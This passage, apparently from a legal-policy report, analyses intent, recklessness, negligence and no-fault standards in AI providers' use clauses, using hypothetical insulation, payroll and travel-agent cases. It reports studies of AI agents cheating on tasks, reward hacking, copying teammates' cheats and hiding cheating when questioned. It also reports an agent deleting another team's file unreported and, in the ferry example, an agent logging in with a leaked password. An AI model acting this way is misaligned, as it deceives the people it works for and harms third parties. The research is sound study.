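| Reads about the eight invented depths and changes nothing | yes | yes |
| Reads about them but sincerely and foolishly assumes an update has fixed the problem | probably not | probably |
| Never tests the agent or hears about the problem | no | only if the risk was obvious anyway |
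| Blocks forms without photographs, but one false form still gets through | no | no |

The insulation company submits claims to a federal programme, so the False Claims Act already applies to it. A use clause with the same standard would add little to the company's obligations, at least for those claims.

Recklessness can also apply to companies that help other people do harm. California's AB 621, passed in 2025, lets people depicted in sexual deepfakes without their consent sue anyone who recklessly aids or abets the making or sharing of the images. The law presumes a violation if a company receives evidence about a deepfake site and, more than 30 days later, is still supplying a service the site needs to operate. A hosting firm that ignores a complaint without checking it, because it thinks the complaint is probably mistaken, could therefore be liable, whereas under a pure knowledge standard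 it could say that it was never sure.

### Whether people can tell knowledge from recklessness

If a clause forbids only "knowing" misuse, whether a user has breached it can depend on whether they acted knowingly or recklessly. In *Sorting Guilty Minds*, Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) tested whether ordinary people can tell these two mental states apart. They gave participants short scenarios in which someone causes harm and asked them to identify the person's state of mind or decide on a punishment.

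Participants were good at recognising purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, even without the Code's definitions, but they could not reliably distinguish knowing from reckless conduct. The ABA Journal's *Jurors Confuse Knowing and Reckless Conduct, Study Finds* quotes the researchers' suggested reforms, which include better jury instructions, new definitions, and "abandoning the distinction" between the two categories, entirely or only in homicide cases.

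Later experiments were more encouraging. In *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018), Ginther and Shen tested judgments about facts, such as whether someone carrying a briefcase knew it contained drugs, rather than about harmful results. With little or no training, participants applied the Code's categories largely as its drafters had assumed, but they tended to think recklessness was enough for criminal punishment where the law usually requires knowledge.

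*Contrasting Guilty Minds* investigates whether people interpret words like "knowingly" and "recklessly" differently depending on the alternatives they have in mind. Jurors often hear several of these terms defined side by side, but a use clause may contain only one. If the alternatives do affect interpretation, someone applying a clause that contains only "knowingly" could understand the word more broadly than a juror would.

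A clause against "knowingly submitting false records" is therefore risky for the insulation company. Its manager knew about a 4% error rate but not which forms were false, so a lawyer would probably call her reckless. A reviewer at the provider might decide that she acted knowingly, especially if the reviewer thinks she deserves to lose her account, while another could read the same emails and clear her.

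A provider can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing "knowingly or recklessly". The boundary then lies between recklessness and negligence, and participants in the 2011 study were good at recognising negligent conduct. A customer that wants reckless conduct to fall outside the clause should ask for a definition of "knowingly", because the word alone may not exclude it. The participants were members of the public judging short stories, so lawyers with the Code's text may do better, but many decisions about AI accounts never reach a lawyer.

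### Honesty and vague goals

Vague instructions can make it easier for people to cheat. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked participants to report ten private die rolls and paid them one cent per point. An honest participant could expect to earn about 35 cents, while someone who reported ten sixes would earn 60.

The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a machine through one of three interfaces.

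| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | reported each roll | about 95% |
| Rules | specified which number the machine should report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Training examples | chose a dataset of honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest reports | about 50% |
| Goal | set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

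Köbis and colleagues attribute this to the moral discomfort of giving an explicit order to cheat. People who write "if the roll is 1, report 6" can see that they are lying, but they can get the same money by turning a dial towards profit, without having to say how.

In a second study of 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half delegated, whichever interface they had, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study. The dial may explain part of the drop in honesty, since only one of its seven settings put accuracy entirely first. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

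Another 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, for both a human and a machine. By their own account, they requested some cheating in about 25% of the instructions, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. There was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. The vague interfaces therefore seem to have encouraged dishonesty more than simply using a machine did.

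However, machines complied with these requests far more often than humans did. When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Across this task and a similar one about tax, human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of such instructions, even though refusing cost them money.

Warnings reduced the models' compliance. The most effective was a specific ban at the end of the user's instructions: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective. These models are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

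An intent threshold would treat people differently even if they chose the same dial setting. One may have wanted false reports, while another may have thought them likely and not cared, and a provider would see no difference between them. A recklessness clause covers both. It would excuse someone who sincerely thought that "maximize profit" meant profit from honest reports, although few people would probably read the dial that way in a game where lying was the only way to earn more.

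### Agents that cheat unasked

Agents also cheat when nobody asks them to. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, scored as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test covers tampering with a scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing boundaries. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

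| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so choosing a model can itself be a decision about risk. Small differences between models are less meaningful because the confidence intervals can be wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Results from 25 scenarios also can't be used to predict how often an agent will make up a measurement such as the depth of attic insulation.

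How a customer sets up its agents matters too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. If the insulation company ran a team of agents with a shared record of past forms, it might therefore need to remove any false form it caught from that record.

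Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

Better instructions can help. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that a chess game would test "your ability". The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang added that the model's own ability meant its knowledge and reasoning, it used the program in none of five attempts, and lost. Five attempts are few, but if the definition had only halved the rate of use, the chance of five in a row without the program would have been about 3%.

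Hoang also questions whether the first 20 attempts were cheating, since a model trained to use tools could reasonably treat them as part of its ability. If they were not cheating, the person who wrote the instruction is more responsible for the result than might be inferred from the table of cheating rates.

### When a vague instruction is reckless

The insulation company's manager wanted approvals and didn't intend the forms to be false. She was arguably still reckless, because she had read the results of her own test, in which the agent invented insulation depths on the same kind of form. She only needed to be aware that some forms would probably be false, even if she couldn't predict which ones.

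Her instruction to "get every claim approved first time" then made the problem worse, or at least did nothing to reduce it. It gave the agent a reason to complete the form rather than stop and ask about a missing photograph, and she didn't add that an incomplete form is better than an invented one.

The risk was also substantial. If the company files 1,500 forms a month and the test was representative, about 60 of them will be false:

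1,500 × 0.04 = 60

Each false form may lead the government to pay for work the company didn't do properly, and may leave a family in a cold house. The manager could have prevented most of this with an afternoon's work, by blocking forms without photographs and telling the agent never to estimate a depth. She had no good reason to leave the risk in place. She knew about it and consciously disregarded it by launching the agent anyway. This is true even if she didn't want a false form or know that any particular form was false.

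Managers routinely give human staff vague goals, such as a sales target, without being called reckless. They can usually rely on employees to know that lying is forbidden, and on some of them to refuse if asked to lie, which makes delegating to staff different from delegating to AI agents. In the die-roll experiment, the human agents refused far more often than the machines, though the experiment compared responses to explicit requests and so is only indirect evidence about vague ones. Even with human staff, a manager who has read that 4% of an employee's forms are invented, and responds only by asking for more approvals, would be reckless.

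Customers could also reply that agents are useful because nobody has to spell everything out. This is partly right, because an instruction that lists every forbidden shortcut would be long and still incomplete. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) introduced a benchmark partly to test whether prompts can prevent exploits they don't anticipate. But the manager had already seen the shortcut that mattered, so she could forbid it and leave the agent free to decide everything else. Working honestly may then produce worse results, as it did when the chess model lost its games. Here, some claims would take longer.

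A stronger objection is that the agent may invent depths less often than the staff it replaced. If staff used to invent them on 6% of forms, or 90 a month, the agent prevents 30 false forms a month. Replacing the staff is then justifiable, but the manager still has no justification for leaving out a cheap check that would prevent most of the other 60. If no such check existed, the manager would have a good defence under a recklessness standard.

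Public reports that even the best agent sometimes cheats don't make every customer reckless for using one, because recklessness requires a risk that is substantial and unjustifiable for the task. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of tests poses little risk when it drafts letters that someone reads before sending. But a customer that has seen a rate above 50% would struggle to justify giving the same agent unsupervised control of official records.

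How much damage a failure could do matters as well as how often agents fail. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 79% of the incidents negligible or minor, 17% significant and 3% severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people probably report dramatic failures more often than trivial ones. The ratings still suggest that most failures are recoverable, so a customer should worry most about tasks where a failure couldn't be undone.

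A provider could write this standard into a clause:

> A customer acts recklessly if it learns that an agent has broken this policy on a task and then assigns the agent similar tasks without taking any serious step to prevent another violation.

The clause gives customers fair warning and doesn't punish the first failure. But a customer who never tests an agent may never learn that the agent has broken the policy, unless the provider sends its own test results.

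### Agents without intentions

So far, this section has considered the manager's state of mind. The agent chose to invent the depths, but that doesn't mean it had a state of mind the law should recognise. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI agents don't have intentions the way humans do. If liability depends on intention, companies could escape liability by having an AI program do what would be unlawful if a person did it deliberately.

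Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, which assess conduct regardless of what the agent intended. The responsible parties are the people and companies that design, deploy and use the program, not the program itself. They also argue that a company should not get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. The insulation company would therefore have to supervise its forms at least as carefully as it did when employees filled them in.

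This argument supports a standard below recklessness as the Model Penal Code defines it. If the manager never tested the agent, she did not consciously disregard a risk, and a subjective recklessness clause would excuse her even though the agent submitted just as many false forms. But Ayres and Balkin's concern is weaker for use clauses than for crimes or torts that require intent, because a recklessness clause already depends on the state of mind of the human who deployed the agent, not on the agent's.

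In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) point to experiments in which autonomous agents persist with goals and form their own strategies. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a specific purpose, and they don't think this requires giving AI systems legal personhood.

Researchers who study agents already use similar language. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. It scores each case partly by how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond its intended scope. The word is useful for describing behaviour, but its use doesn't show that an agent has knowledge in the legal sense.

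If courts treat an agent's conduct as intentional, an intent threshold could protect a customer less when it uses an agent than when it uses ordinary software. Suppose the insulation company had promised only not to "intentionally" submit false records. If a court decided that the agent invented the depths intentionally, and attributed that intention to the company as it would an employee's, the company would be in breach even though no human there wanted or knew about the false forms. The parties can prevent this by stating in the clause that "intentionally" refers only to the intentions of the customer's human staff, and by covering the agent's conduct in a separate rule.

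## Negligence and duties to prevent misuse

The insulation company's manager was reckless because she had read about the false forms and carried on. Many customers never notice the risk, but they can still breach a negligence standard.

Suppose a payroll company pays 6,000 workers on behalf of 80 employers. Its AI assistant lets workers change the bank account that receives their wages. A fraudster poses as 1,250 of them and diverts $5 million to accounts he controls. Nobody at the company had considered that someone might fool the assistant this way. The company had promised its AI provider to "take reasonable care to prevent fraud through the service".

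### Ordinary and criminal negligence

In tort law, the civil law of wrongs, people are negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would in the same situation. They owe compensation if they had a duty to take care and their lapse caused harm. The payroll company accepted such a duty in its contract, so the provider can rely on the promise itself.

The company was not reckless in the Model Penal Code's sense, because nobody there consciously disregarded a risk. The provider can show negligence by comparing what the staff did with what a careful payroll company would have done, without having to find out what they were thinking. Published warnings about stolen wages would be useful evidence, as would competitors' practice of phoning workers before changing an account.

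Criminal negligence requires a much worse lapse than civil negligence does. Under section 2.02(2)(d) of the *Model Penal Code*, it must be a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. New York judges tell jurors that criminal negligence is not the kind they may know from civil lawsuits, and that it involves seriously blameworthy conduct (Law of Self Defense, *NY CJI2d 125.10 Criminally Negligent Homicide*).

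If a payroll company texted workers a security code before redirecting their wages but forgot to block recently changed phone numbers, that might be ordinary negligence. If it redirected a worker's wages for any stranger who typed the worker's name, that would be much closer to a gross deviation from reasonable care. A use clause that requires "reasonable care" normally sets the civil standard of ordinary negligence, so the company could breach it in either case. A customer that wants to be liable only for the worst lapses should ask for the words "gross negligence", though courts differ on what they mean.

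### The Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from Learned Hand, an American judge. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board. Hand suggested that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it could expect to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. If a precaution lowers the probability without eliminating it, P is the amount of the reduction.

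Suppose the payroll company could pay $40,000 a year for monitoring that flags unusual account changes. This would cut the yearly chance of a $5 million theft from 3% to 1%:

(0.03 − 0.01) × $5,000,000 = $100,000

The company would spend $40,000 to prevent an expected loss of $100,000, so it is negligent to go without the monitoring.

The formula also shows when a customer has done enough. If a second system cost another $60,000 and cut the chance of theft from 1% to 0.5%, it would prevent an expected loss of only $25,000. The company would not be negligent for leaving it out, even if a theft followed.

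In practice, a company launching a new AI assistant has no record of thefts from which to calculate 3% or 1%. It can work backwards instead:

$40,000 ÷ $5,000,000 = 0.8%

The monitoring is worth buying if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 0.8 percentage points. The answer is clear if all plausible estimates are well above 0.8 or all are well below it. But if one expert predicts a reduction of 0.2 points and another predicts 4, the two estimates lead to opposite answers. After the theft, a court may also overestimate how likely it was, because events tend to seem more predictable once they have happened.

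The formula includes everyone's losses, but a company setting its budget may consider only its own. If the payroll company expects to repay only a tenth of the stolen wages, the monitoring saves it $10,000 a year and costs $40,000. A lawsuit can correct this if the workers can sue and the company can pay. The provider's contract may not, because the provider has lost little and the workers are not parties to the contract. A drafter can help by requiring care to prevent harm "to anyone" and by letting the provider suspend the service before a loss occurs.

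The formula also doesn't account for who suffers the harm. A $4,000 loss that a large employer would barely notice may leave a worker without her home. Some harms, such as a fake nude image, have no obvious dollar value, so whoever assigns one largely decides whether a precaution was reasonable.

### From care to procedures

An instruction to be reasonable gives a compliance department little practical guidance. Anti-bribery and anti-fraud law therefore encourages companies to adopt particular procedures by making them a defence or a reason for leniency.

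Section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010 makes a company guilty if someone acting on its behalf pays a bribe. The company's only defence, according to a guide on the legal publishing site Mondaq, is that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. This is stricter than ordinary negligence because the company has to prove that it was careful, which is hard to do without records.

A similar offence of failing to prevent fraud has been in force since 1 September 2025, as Gateley's *Corporate criminal liability* confirms. It applies to organisations that meet at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. The Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), gives the example of a technical manager who falsifies data on his company's discharges into a river to help the company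 avoid penalties. The company could be guilty even if no director knew, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud.

The fraud offence requires the person who commits the fraud to be dishonest and to intend to benefit the organisation or its clients, but it doesn't require a guilty state of mind from the organisation itself. These thresholds would miss much of the misuse that worries AI providers. The offence doesn't cover the payroll theft, because the fraudster didn't work for the company or mean to benefit it. It may not cover the insulation company either, because an AI agent invented the depths and no human there had committed fraud. A provider that borrows the "failure to prevent" model therefore has to state whose misuse the customer must prevent, and include users and AI agents if it wants them covered.

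The Home Office bases reasonable procedures on six principles:

- top-level commitment
- risk assessment
- proportionate procedures
- due diligence
- communication, including training
- monitoring and review

According to the Fraud Advisory Panel's *Failure to prevent fraud offence*, the six principles in the fraud guidance also underlie the guidance on bribery and tax evasion. Whether an organisation follows them doesn't by itself decide whether it has a defence.

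Of the six principles, risk assessment is the most useful for AI. The Home Office accepts that an organisation may sometimes reasonably do nothing about a particular risk, but considers it rarely reasonable not to have assessed the risks at all. It also expects organisations to record who decided to leave a risk alone. A payroll company that had to list the ways people might misuse its assistant would probably have thought of impersonation. If the company never made the list, a provider could object at launch instead of waiting for a theft.

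The Home Office recognises that an organisation in a long supply chain can usually control only its relationship with the company it contracts with. It suggests that the organisation ask that company to impose similar terms on the next one. An integrator could likewise require its clients to check their users, without promising to watch every user itself.

### The US Justice Department's questions

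The United States has no general defence of this kind. Instead, federal prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to bring charges and how large a penalty to seek. The three main questions in the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) are whether the programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice.

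The department added questions about AI in September 2024. Prosecutors may ask how a company assesses AI's effect on its ability to obey criminal law, and how it reduces the potential for "deliberate or reckless misuse", including by its own staff. They may also ask about "unintended consequences", whether controls keep the technology to its intended purposes, and what standard of human decision-making the company compares the AI with. To answer the last question, a customer that defends an imperfect tool by saying its staff made more mistakes would need error figures for the tool and the staff.

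In December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced further guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*, describes six principles. One is that delegating a task to AI doesn't change the elements of a crime, so a company is not guilty of a crime merely because its agent did something unexpected. Poor controls also don't by themselves prove the intent or knowledge that most crimes require, even when the result is bad.

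Prosecutors should consider what a company allowed its AI to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risk. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, quotes the warning that instructions to "follow the law" do not "by themselves establish effectiveness". A payroll company, for example, could not rely on a line in its AI assistant's instructions that says "prevent fraud" alone.

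Prosecutors should also check whether the company's records reliably show what people and AI systems did. Robinson notes that the memo lists zero data retention as one choice prosecutors should test for reasonableness. A hospital could defend this choice by citing patient privacy and its own access logs. The payroll company would have a weaker case, because it could not trace a theft without a record of account changes. The memo creates no new legal duties, so keeping few records is not an offence in itself.

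| | UK bribery offence | UK fraud offence | US compliance guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies it applies to | any size | large only | any size |
| Effect of good procedures | full defence | full defence | may reduce charges or penalties |
| Who has to be persuaded | the court, by the company | the court, by the company | prosecutors |

### Whether these duties change conduct

There is reasonable evidence that duties to prevent wrongdoing make large companies adopt procedures to prevent it. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime reports that industries operating in Britain quickly adopted the basic anti-bribery practices in the official guidance, before the first formal action under section 7. An early study cited in the Global Anticorruption Blog's *The UK’s Failure-to-Prevent-Bribery Offense Has Succeeded in Preventing Bribery* (2025) found that large public companies strengthened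 their compliance programmes and checks on business partners.

This is weaker evidence that companies paid fewer bribes. Bribery is secret, so nobody has a reliable count from before or after the act. Many of the same companies were also subject to American anti-bribery law, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to section 7.

Macfarlanes' *Bribery Act 2010 10 years in numbers* reports 99 convictions under the act, only two of them under section 7, based on a freedom of information request. Convictions understate enforcement because prosecutors often use deferred prosecution agreements, in which a company pays and reforms to avoid a trial. The Global Anticorruption Blog puts the total from these settlements at more than £1 billion. In a thesis, Mills questions whether this pattern reflects failure to prevent or "a failure to prosecute".

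Fear of enforcement seems to motivate compliance. In an OECD study cited in WilmerHale's *Bribery Act 2010* (2021), more than 80% of respondents said that avoiding prosecution or protecting their company's reputation was a significant reason for anti-corruption compliance. WilmerHale warns that companies may stop paying for strong programmes if they see few convictions. In the first half of 2026, the UK's Serious Fraud Office had one prosecution collapse and reached its first deferred prosecution agreement in several years, according to Law360's *The Top White-Collar Crime Cases In 2026* (2026).

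Smaller companies may not change because they haven't heard of the duty. A 2015 government study found that a third of small and medium-sized firms had not heard of the Bribery Act, according to the trade publication WealthBriefing. The fraud offence is too new to have produced much evidence. Hywel Dda University Health Board's paper *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* shows that the Welsh board was reviewing its anti-fraud procedures because of the offence, which is again evidence about procedures and not about fraud.

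AI providers could reasonably expect a duty of care to make their large customers do more risk assessments and monitoring. They have less reason to expect it to reduce misuse unless they check whether those measures work. Providers can suspend an account in a day, which gives them one advantage over prosecutors.

### Human review as a duty of care

Some AI policies already contain duties of this kind. Anthropic sets extra requirements for recommendations in 11 high-risk areas, including housing, credit, insurance and medicine. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before the customer delivers it as advice or acts on it. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI was involved.

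A letting agent could breach this rule without meaning any harm. Suppose she uses a model to rank 300 applications for a flat, and her software sends the rejections overnight while her reviewer is off sick. She has broken the rule even if every rejection was correct. In tort, by contrast, a claimant could usually recover for her carelessness only if it caused harm.

The word "meaningfully" brings back the question of what is reasonable. A reviewer who approves 400 rejections an hour spends nine seconds on each:

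3,600 ÷ 400 = 9

A short review might be enough to confirm that an applicant left a form blank, but not to check a disputed court record. Anthropic sets no minimum review time, so someone has to decide what a careful reviewer would have done.

For machines that could injure people, Anthropic requires a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment, or a controller independent of the model, must also enforce any safety limits, such as those on speed, force or temperature. A factory that only instructs the model to keep a robot arm below a certain speed breaches this requirement, even if the arm has never exceeded that speed.

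OpenAI forbids "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". A 2025 OpenAI policy used the word "decisions" instead of "actions". The current version expressly includes transactions and submissions, which suits AI agents better. Changing a worker's bank account may barely qualify as a decision, but it is arguably a transaction that materially affects her finances. If so, the payroll company needed a human to review the changes.

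Anthropic's review rule probably would not have required this, because it excludes carrying out a decision a person has already made, and the assistant was supposed to carry out workers' own choices. But it sets stricter qualifications for reviewers, who must have training or experience in the field, and a licence where the law requires one. OpenAI requires a licensed professional to be involved when tailored advice needs a licence, but doesn't say how qualified other reviewers must be.

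The two companies also treat favourable decisions differently. Where the law permits, Anthropic's policy lets an insurer use a model to pay a claim in full without prior human review, but requires that review before payment is reduced or refused. This fits the Hand formula, since a mistaken payment usually does the claimant no harm. OpenAI's rule has no such exception, although OpenAI may decide that some favourable actions are not high-stakes.

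### Foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act extends the duty of care to uses that a system's provider did not intend. Article 3 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must evaluate and manage the risks of both intended use and such misuse.

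Suppose a company sells an AI tool for screening job applicants. An employer uses it to choose which staff to make redundant, although the tool has never been tested for that. The seller didn't intend this and may not know about it. But employers are quite likely to try it, so the seller should consider the risk and might, for example, block the upload of staff records.

Negligence can include failing to guard against someone else's deliberate wrongdoing. One person's plan to commit fraud can be a risk that another person should have foreseen, just as a bank has to expect robbers. A clause that forbids only intentional misuse by the customer tends to excuse the customer when a stranger is the one who intended harm, whereas a foreseeability standard requires the customer to guard against that stranger.

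The word "reasonably" limits the duty. The payroll company should foresee that thieves will impersonate workers, because thieves have long done so, but it need not foresee an attack that security researchers have never described. Once someone publishes the attack, it becomes foreseeable, so a risk assessment that was adequate in March may be inadequate in June.

### Vagueness, small customers and paper compliance

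Customers can object that nobody knows in advance what "reasonable" requires. Vitiello (2010), in *Defining the Reasonable Person in the Criminal Law*, shows that criminal law has this problem. The Model Penal Code's drafters deliberately left courts to decide which of a defendant's characteristics the "reasonable person" shares, and Vitiello finds from four self-defence cases that courts have done so inconsistently. A business is easier to judge than a person acting in self-defence, because it has time to plan and competitors to compare it with. But a small AI company could still fairly ask whether the provider will compare it with other small companies or with a bank.

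A drafter can reduce the uncertainty by adding steps that anyone can check:

> The customer must take reasonable care to prevent reasonably foreseeable misuse of the service by its staff, users and AI agents. Before launch and every year afterwards, the customer must list the most serious misuses it can foresee and what it has done about each. If it leaves a risk unaddressed, it must record who decided this and why.

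The payroll company would have breached the second sentence if it had launched the assistant without a list. If it had made an honest list but missed an obscure attack, it would have a good defense under the first sentence.

Small customers have a stronger complaint about cost. A firm that handles millions in wages can easily pay $40,000 for monitoring, but many start-ups can't. Small customers often put less at risk, which partly answers the complaint. If the payroll company served only 60 workers and could lose at most $50,000, the same monitoring would prevent an expected loss of just $1,000, and the company could reasonably go without it. But a two-person company can have three million users, and its small budget doesn't reduce the risk to them. In that case the provider may be the better party to pay, since it can build one monitoring system and spread the cost over thousands of customers.

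The fraud offence exempts small companies, but the Home Office points out that large organisations may impose fraud-prevention terms on the small ones that work for them. Within large companies, the work tends to fall on a few people. In *Worries DOJ is dumping AI responsibilities on compliance departments in ECCP update*, Nicodemus reports concern that the 2024 questions made compliance teams responsible for the safe use of a technology that was still new.

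The most serious practical objection is that customers will produce documents without improving safety. A company can buy a template risk assessment and pay a reviewer to approve everything, and a provider that reads only the paperwork will not notice.

Testing whether the review catches errors is a better check. The letting agent could mix 50 deliberately wrong rankings into a month's work and count how many her reviewer corrects. If he catches 45, the review is useful, but if he catches three, his nine-second approvals are a formality. Prosecutors also give credit for results. Smalley quotes the December memo as saying that detecting misconduct in time to fix and report it can "strongly support" a finding that a programme was working. A use clause that gave the same credit would encourage customers to look for misuse.

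### Whether negligence deserves punishment

Many scholars think the state should not punish negligence at all. In 1963, the American criminal law scholar Jerome Hall argued for excluding it from criminal liability. In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue that people are culpable for the risks they choose to impose, and that someone who never notices a risk hasn't chosen to impose it. They add that telling such a person to pay attention is useless, because at that moment the person doesn't know there is anything to attend to.

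The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had already replied that blame depends on whether people had the normal capacity to take care and a fair opportunity to use it. We blame a signalman who plays cards and forgets the train because he could have remembered it. Hart's reply is persuasive for people who neglect a job they know they have, but less so for someone who is exhausted or not very bright and may have had no real chance of noticing what a reasonable person would.

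Criminal law partly reflects the objection. Under the Model Penal Code, negligence requires a gross deviation from reasonable care. The Code also makes negligent homicide a third-degree felony, while manslaughter, which includes reckless killing, is a second-degree felony (Model Penal Code text on H2O, an online casebook platform). The objection has much less force against a use clause, since the penalty is losing an account rather than a criminal conviction.

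It also fits companies poorly. A tired employee may be unable to notice a risk, but a company can assign someone else to watch for it or require two people to check. The UK fraud offence reflects this difference by letting courts fine an organisation that failed to prevent a fraud, without making employees guilty merely for failing to prevent it.

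## Breach without fault

Under a no-fault clause, the forbidden act or effect is a breach even if the customer took reasonable care. The customer's state of mind affects only how the provider responds.

Suppose a travel agency uses an AI agent to compare ferry fares. It has told the agent to use only public web pages and has watched it do so in 500 test runs. One day a ferry company's site requires a login. The agent finds a staff password left in a public code repository, logs in and downloads unpublished prices.

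### Responsibility for an agent's actions

Under Anthropic's policy, the agency is in breach. The policy bans bypassing authentication systems without authorisation, and makes users "responsible for ensuring that agents they build or deploy" comply with its rules. This covers what agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. "Ensuring" normally means making certain, and the rule has no qualifier such as "reasonable steps", though the agency could argue that the word only means trying hard.

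The phrase "build or deploy" can make two customers responsible for one act. If a software firm built the agent and the agency runs it, both may be in breach because of the same login.

The agent rule incorporates the rest of the policy, including any wording about intent. Anthropic forbids users from "intentionally" bypassing its own guardrails, so if the agent had done that, the parties could argue about whose intention counts. The ban on bypassing other people's security controls doesn't include that word, so the agency has no similar argument.

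A no-fault rule makes the breach easy to establish. The provider only has to show that the agent logged in and that the ferry company didn't allow it, so it can pause the agent the same day without reading the agency's emails. The right response after that is less clear, because Anthropic's policy allows measures from a warning to termination but doesn't match them to particular kinds of breach. American sanctions law has a much more detailed system for matching penalties to violations.

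### Sanctions without fault

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, enforces American economic sanctions. A company that sells to a buyer in a sanctioned country can owe a civil penalty even if it had no reason to know where the buyer was. The sale is a crime only if the company acted willfully.

OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* provide a general framework for choosing a response. The office can take no action, send a cautionary letter, formally find a violation, impose a fine or refer the case to prosecutors. It considers whether the company acted willfully or recklessly and how much its managers knew. It also considers the harm to the sanctions programme, the company's size and experience, its compliance programme, how it fixed the problem and whether it cooperated.

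OFAC sets the base amount of a fine according to whether the case is "egregious" and whether the company reported itself. In judging whether a case is egregious, OFAC gives particular weight to willfulness or recklessness and to awareness of the conduct, according to an analysis on the legal publishing site JD Supra.

Suppose an American company sells an $8,000 software licence through its website to an engineering firm in Tehran, which gave a billing address in Dubai. In 2025, the maximum civil penalty under the main sanctions statute was $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The base amounts would be:

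| | The company reported the sale voluntarily | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | $4,000 (half the value of the sale) | $10,000 (a set amount for sales of this size) |
| Egregious | $188,850 (half the maximum) | $377,700 (the maximum) |

The highest figure is about 94 times the lowest for the same sale. The case would probably belong in the first row if the company's software failed to check where the buyer downloaded the licence. It could belong in the second if a sales manager saw the Tehran address and approved the order to meet a target.

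OFAC then adjusts the base amount. It generally takes up to 25% off for a first violation, which could reduce the $10,000 to $7,500. A company that didn't report itself but cooperates substantially usually gets a reduction of 25% to 40%.

Two cases from 2025 show how widely penalties can vary. In July, the brokerage Interactive Brokers agreed to pay OFAC about $11.8 million over thousands of apparent sanctions violations, including services to customers in Iran, Cuba and Syria. The company had reported itself, and OFAC considered the case non-egregious. A month earlier, OFAC had fined the venture capital firm GVA Capital about $216 million, the legal maximum. GVA had managed an investment for a Russian billionaire it knew was under sanctions, and it had not reported itself.

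### A graded response in a use clause

A provider can't copy the fines, because American courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms that punish a party instead of estimating the other side's loss. But it can grade the measures it already uses. For the ferry login, a scale might look like this:

| What the provider finds about the customer | The customer reported the breach first | It did not |
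|---|---|---|
| It took reasonable care | an agreed fix | a warning and an agreed fix |
| It was careless | a warning and a deadline | no unsupervised agents until it fixes the problem |
| It was reckless or acted on purpose | suspension | termination |

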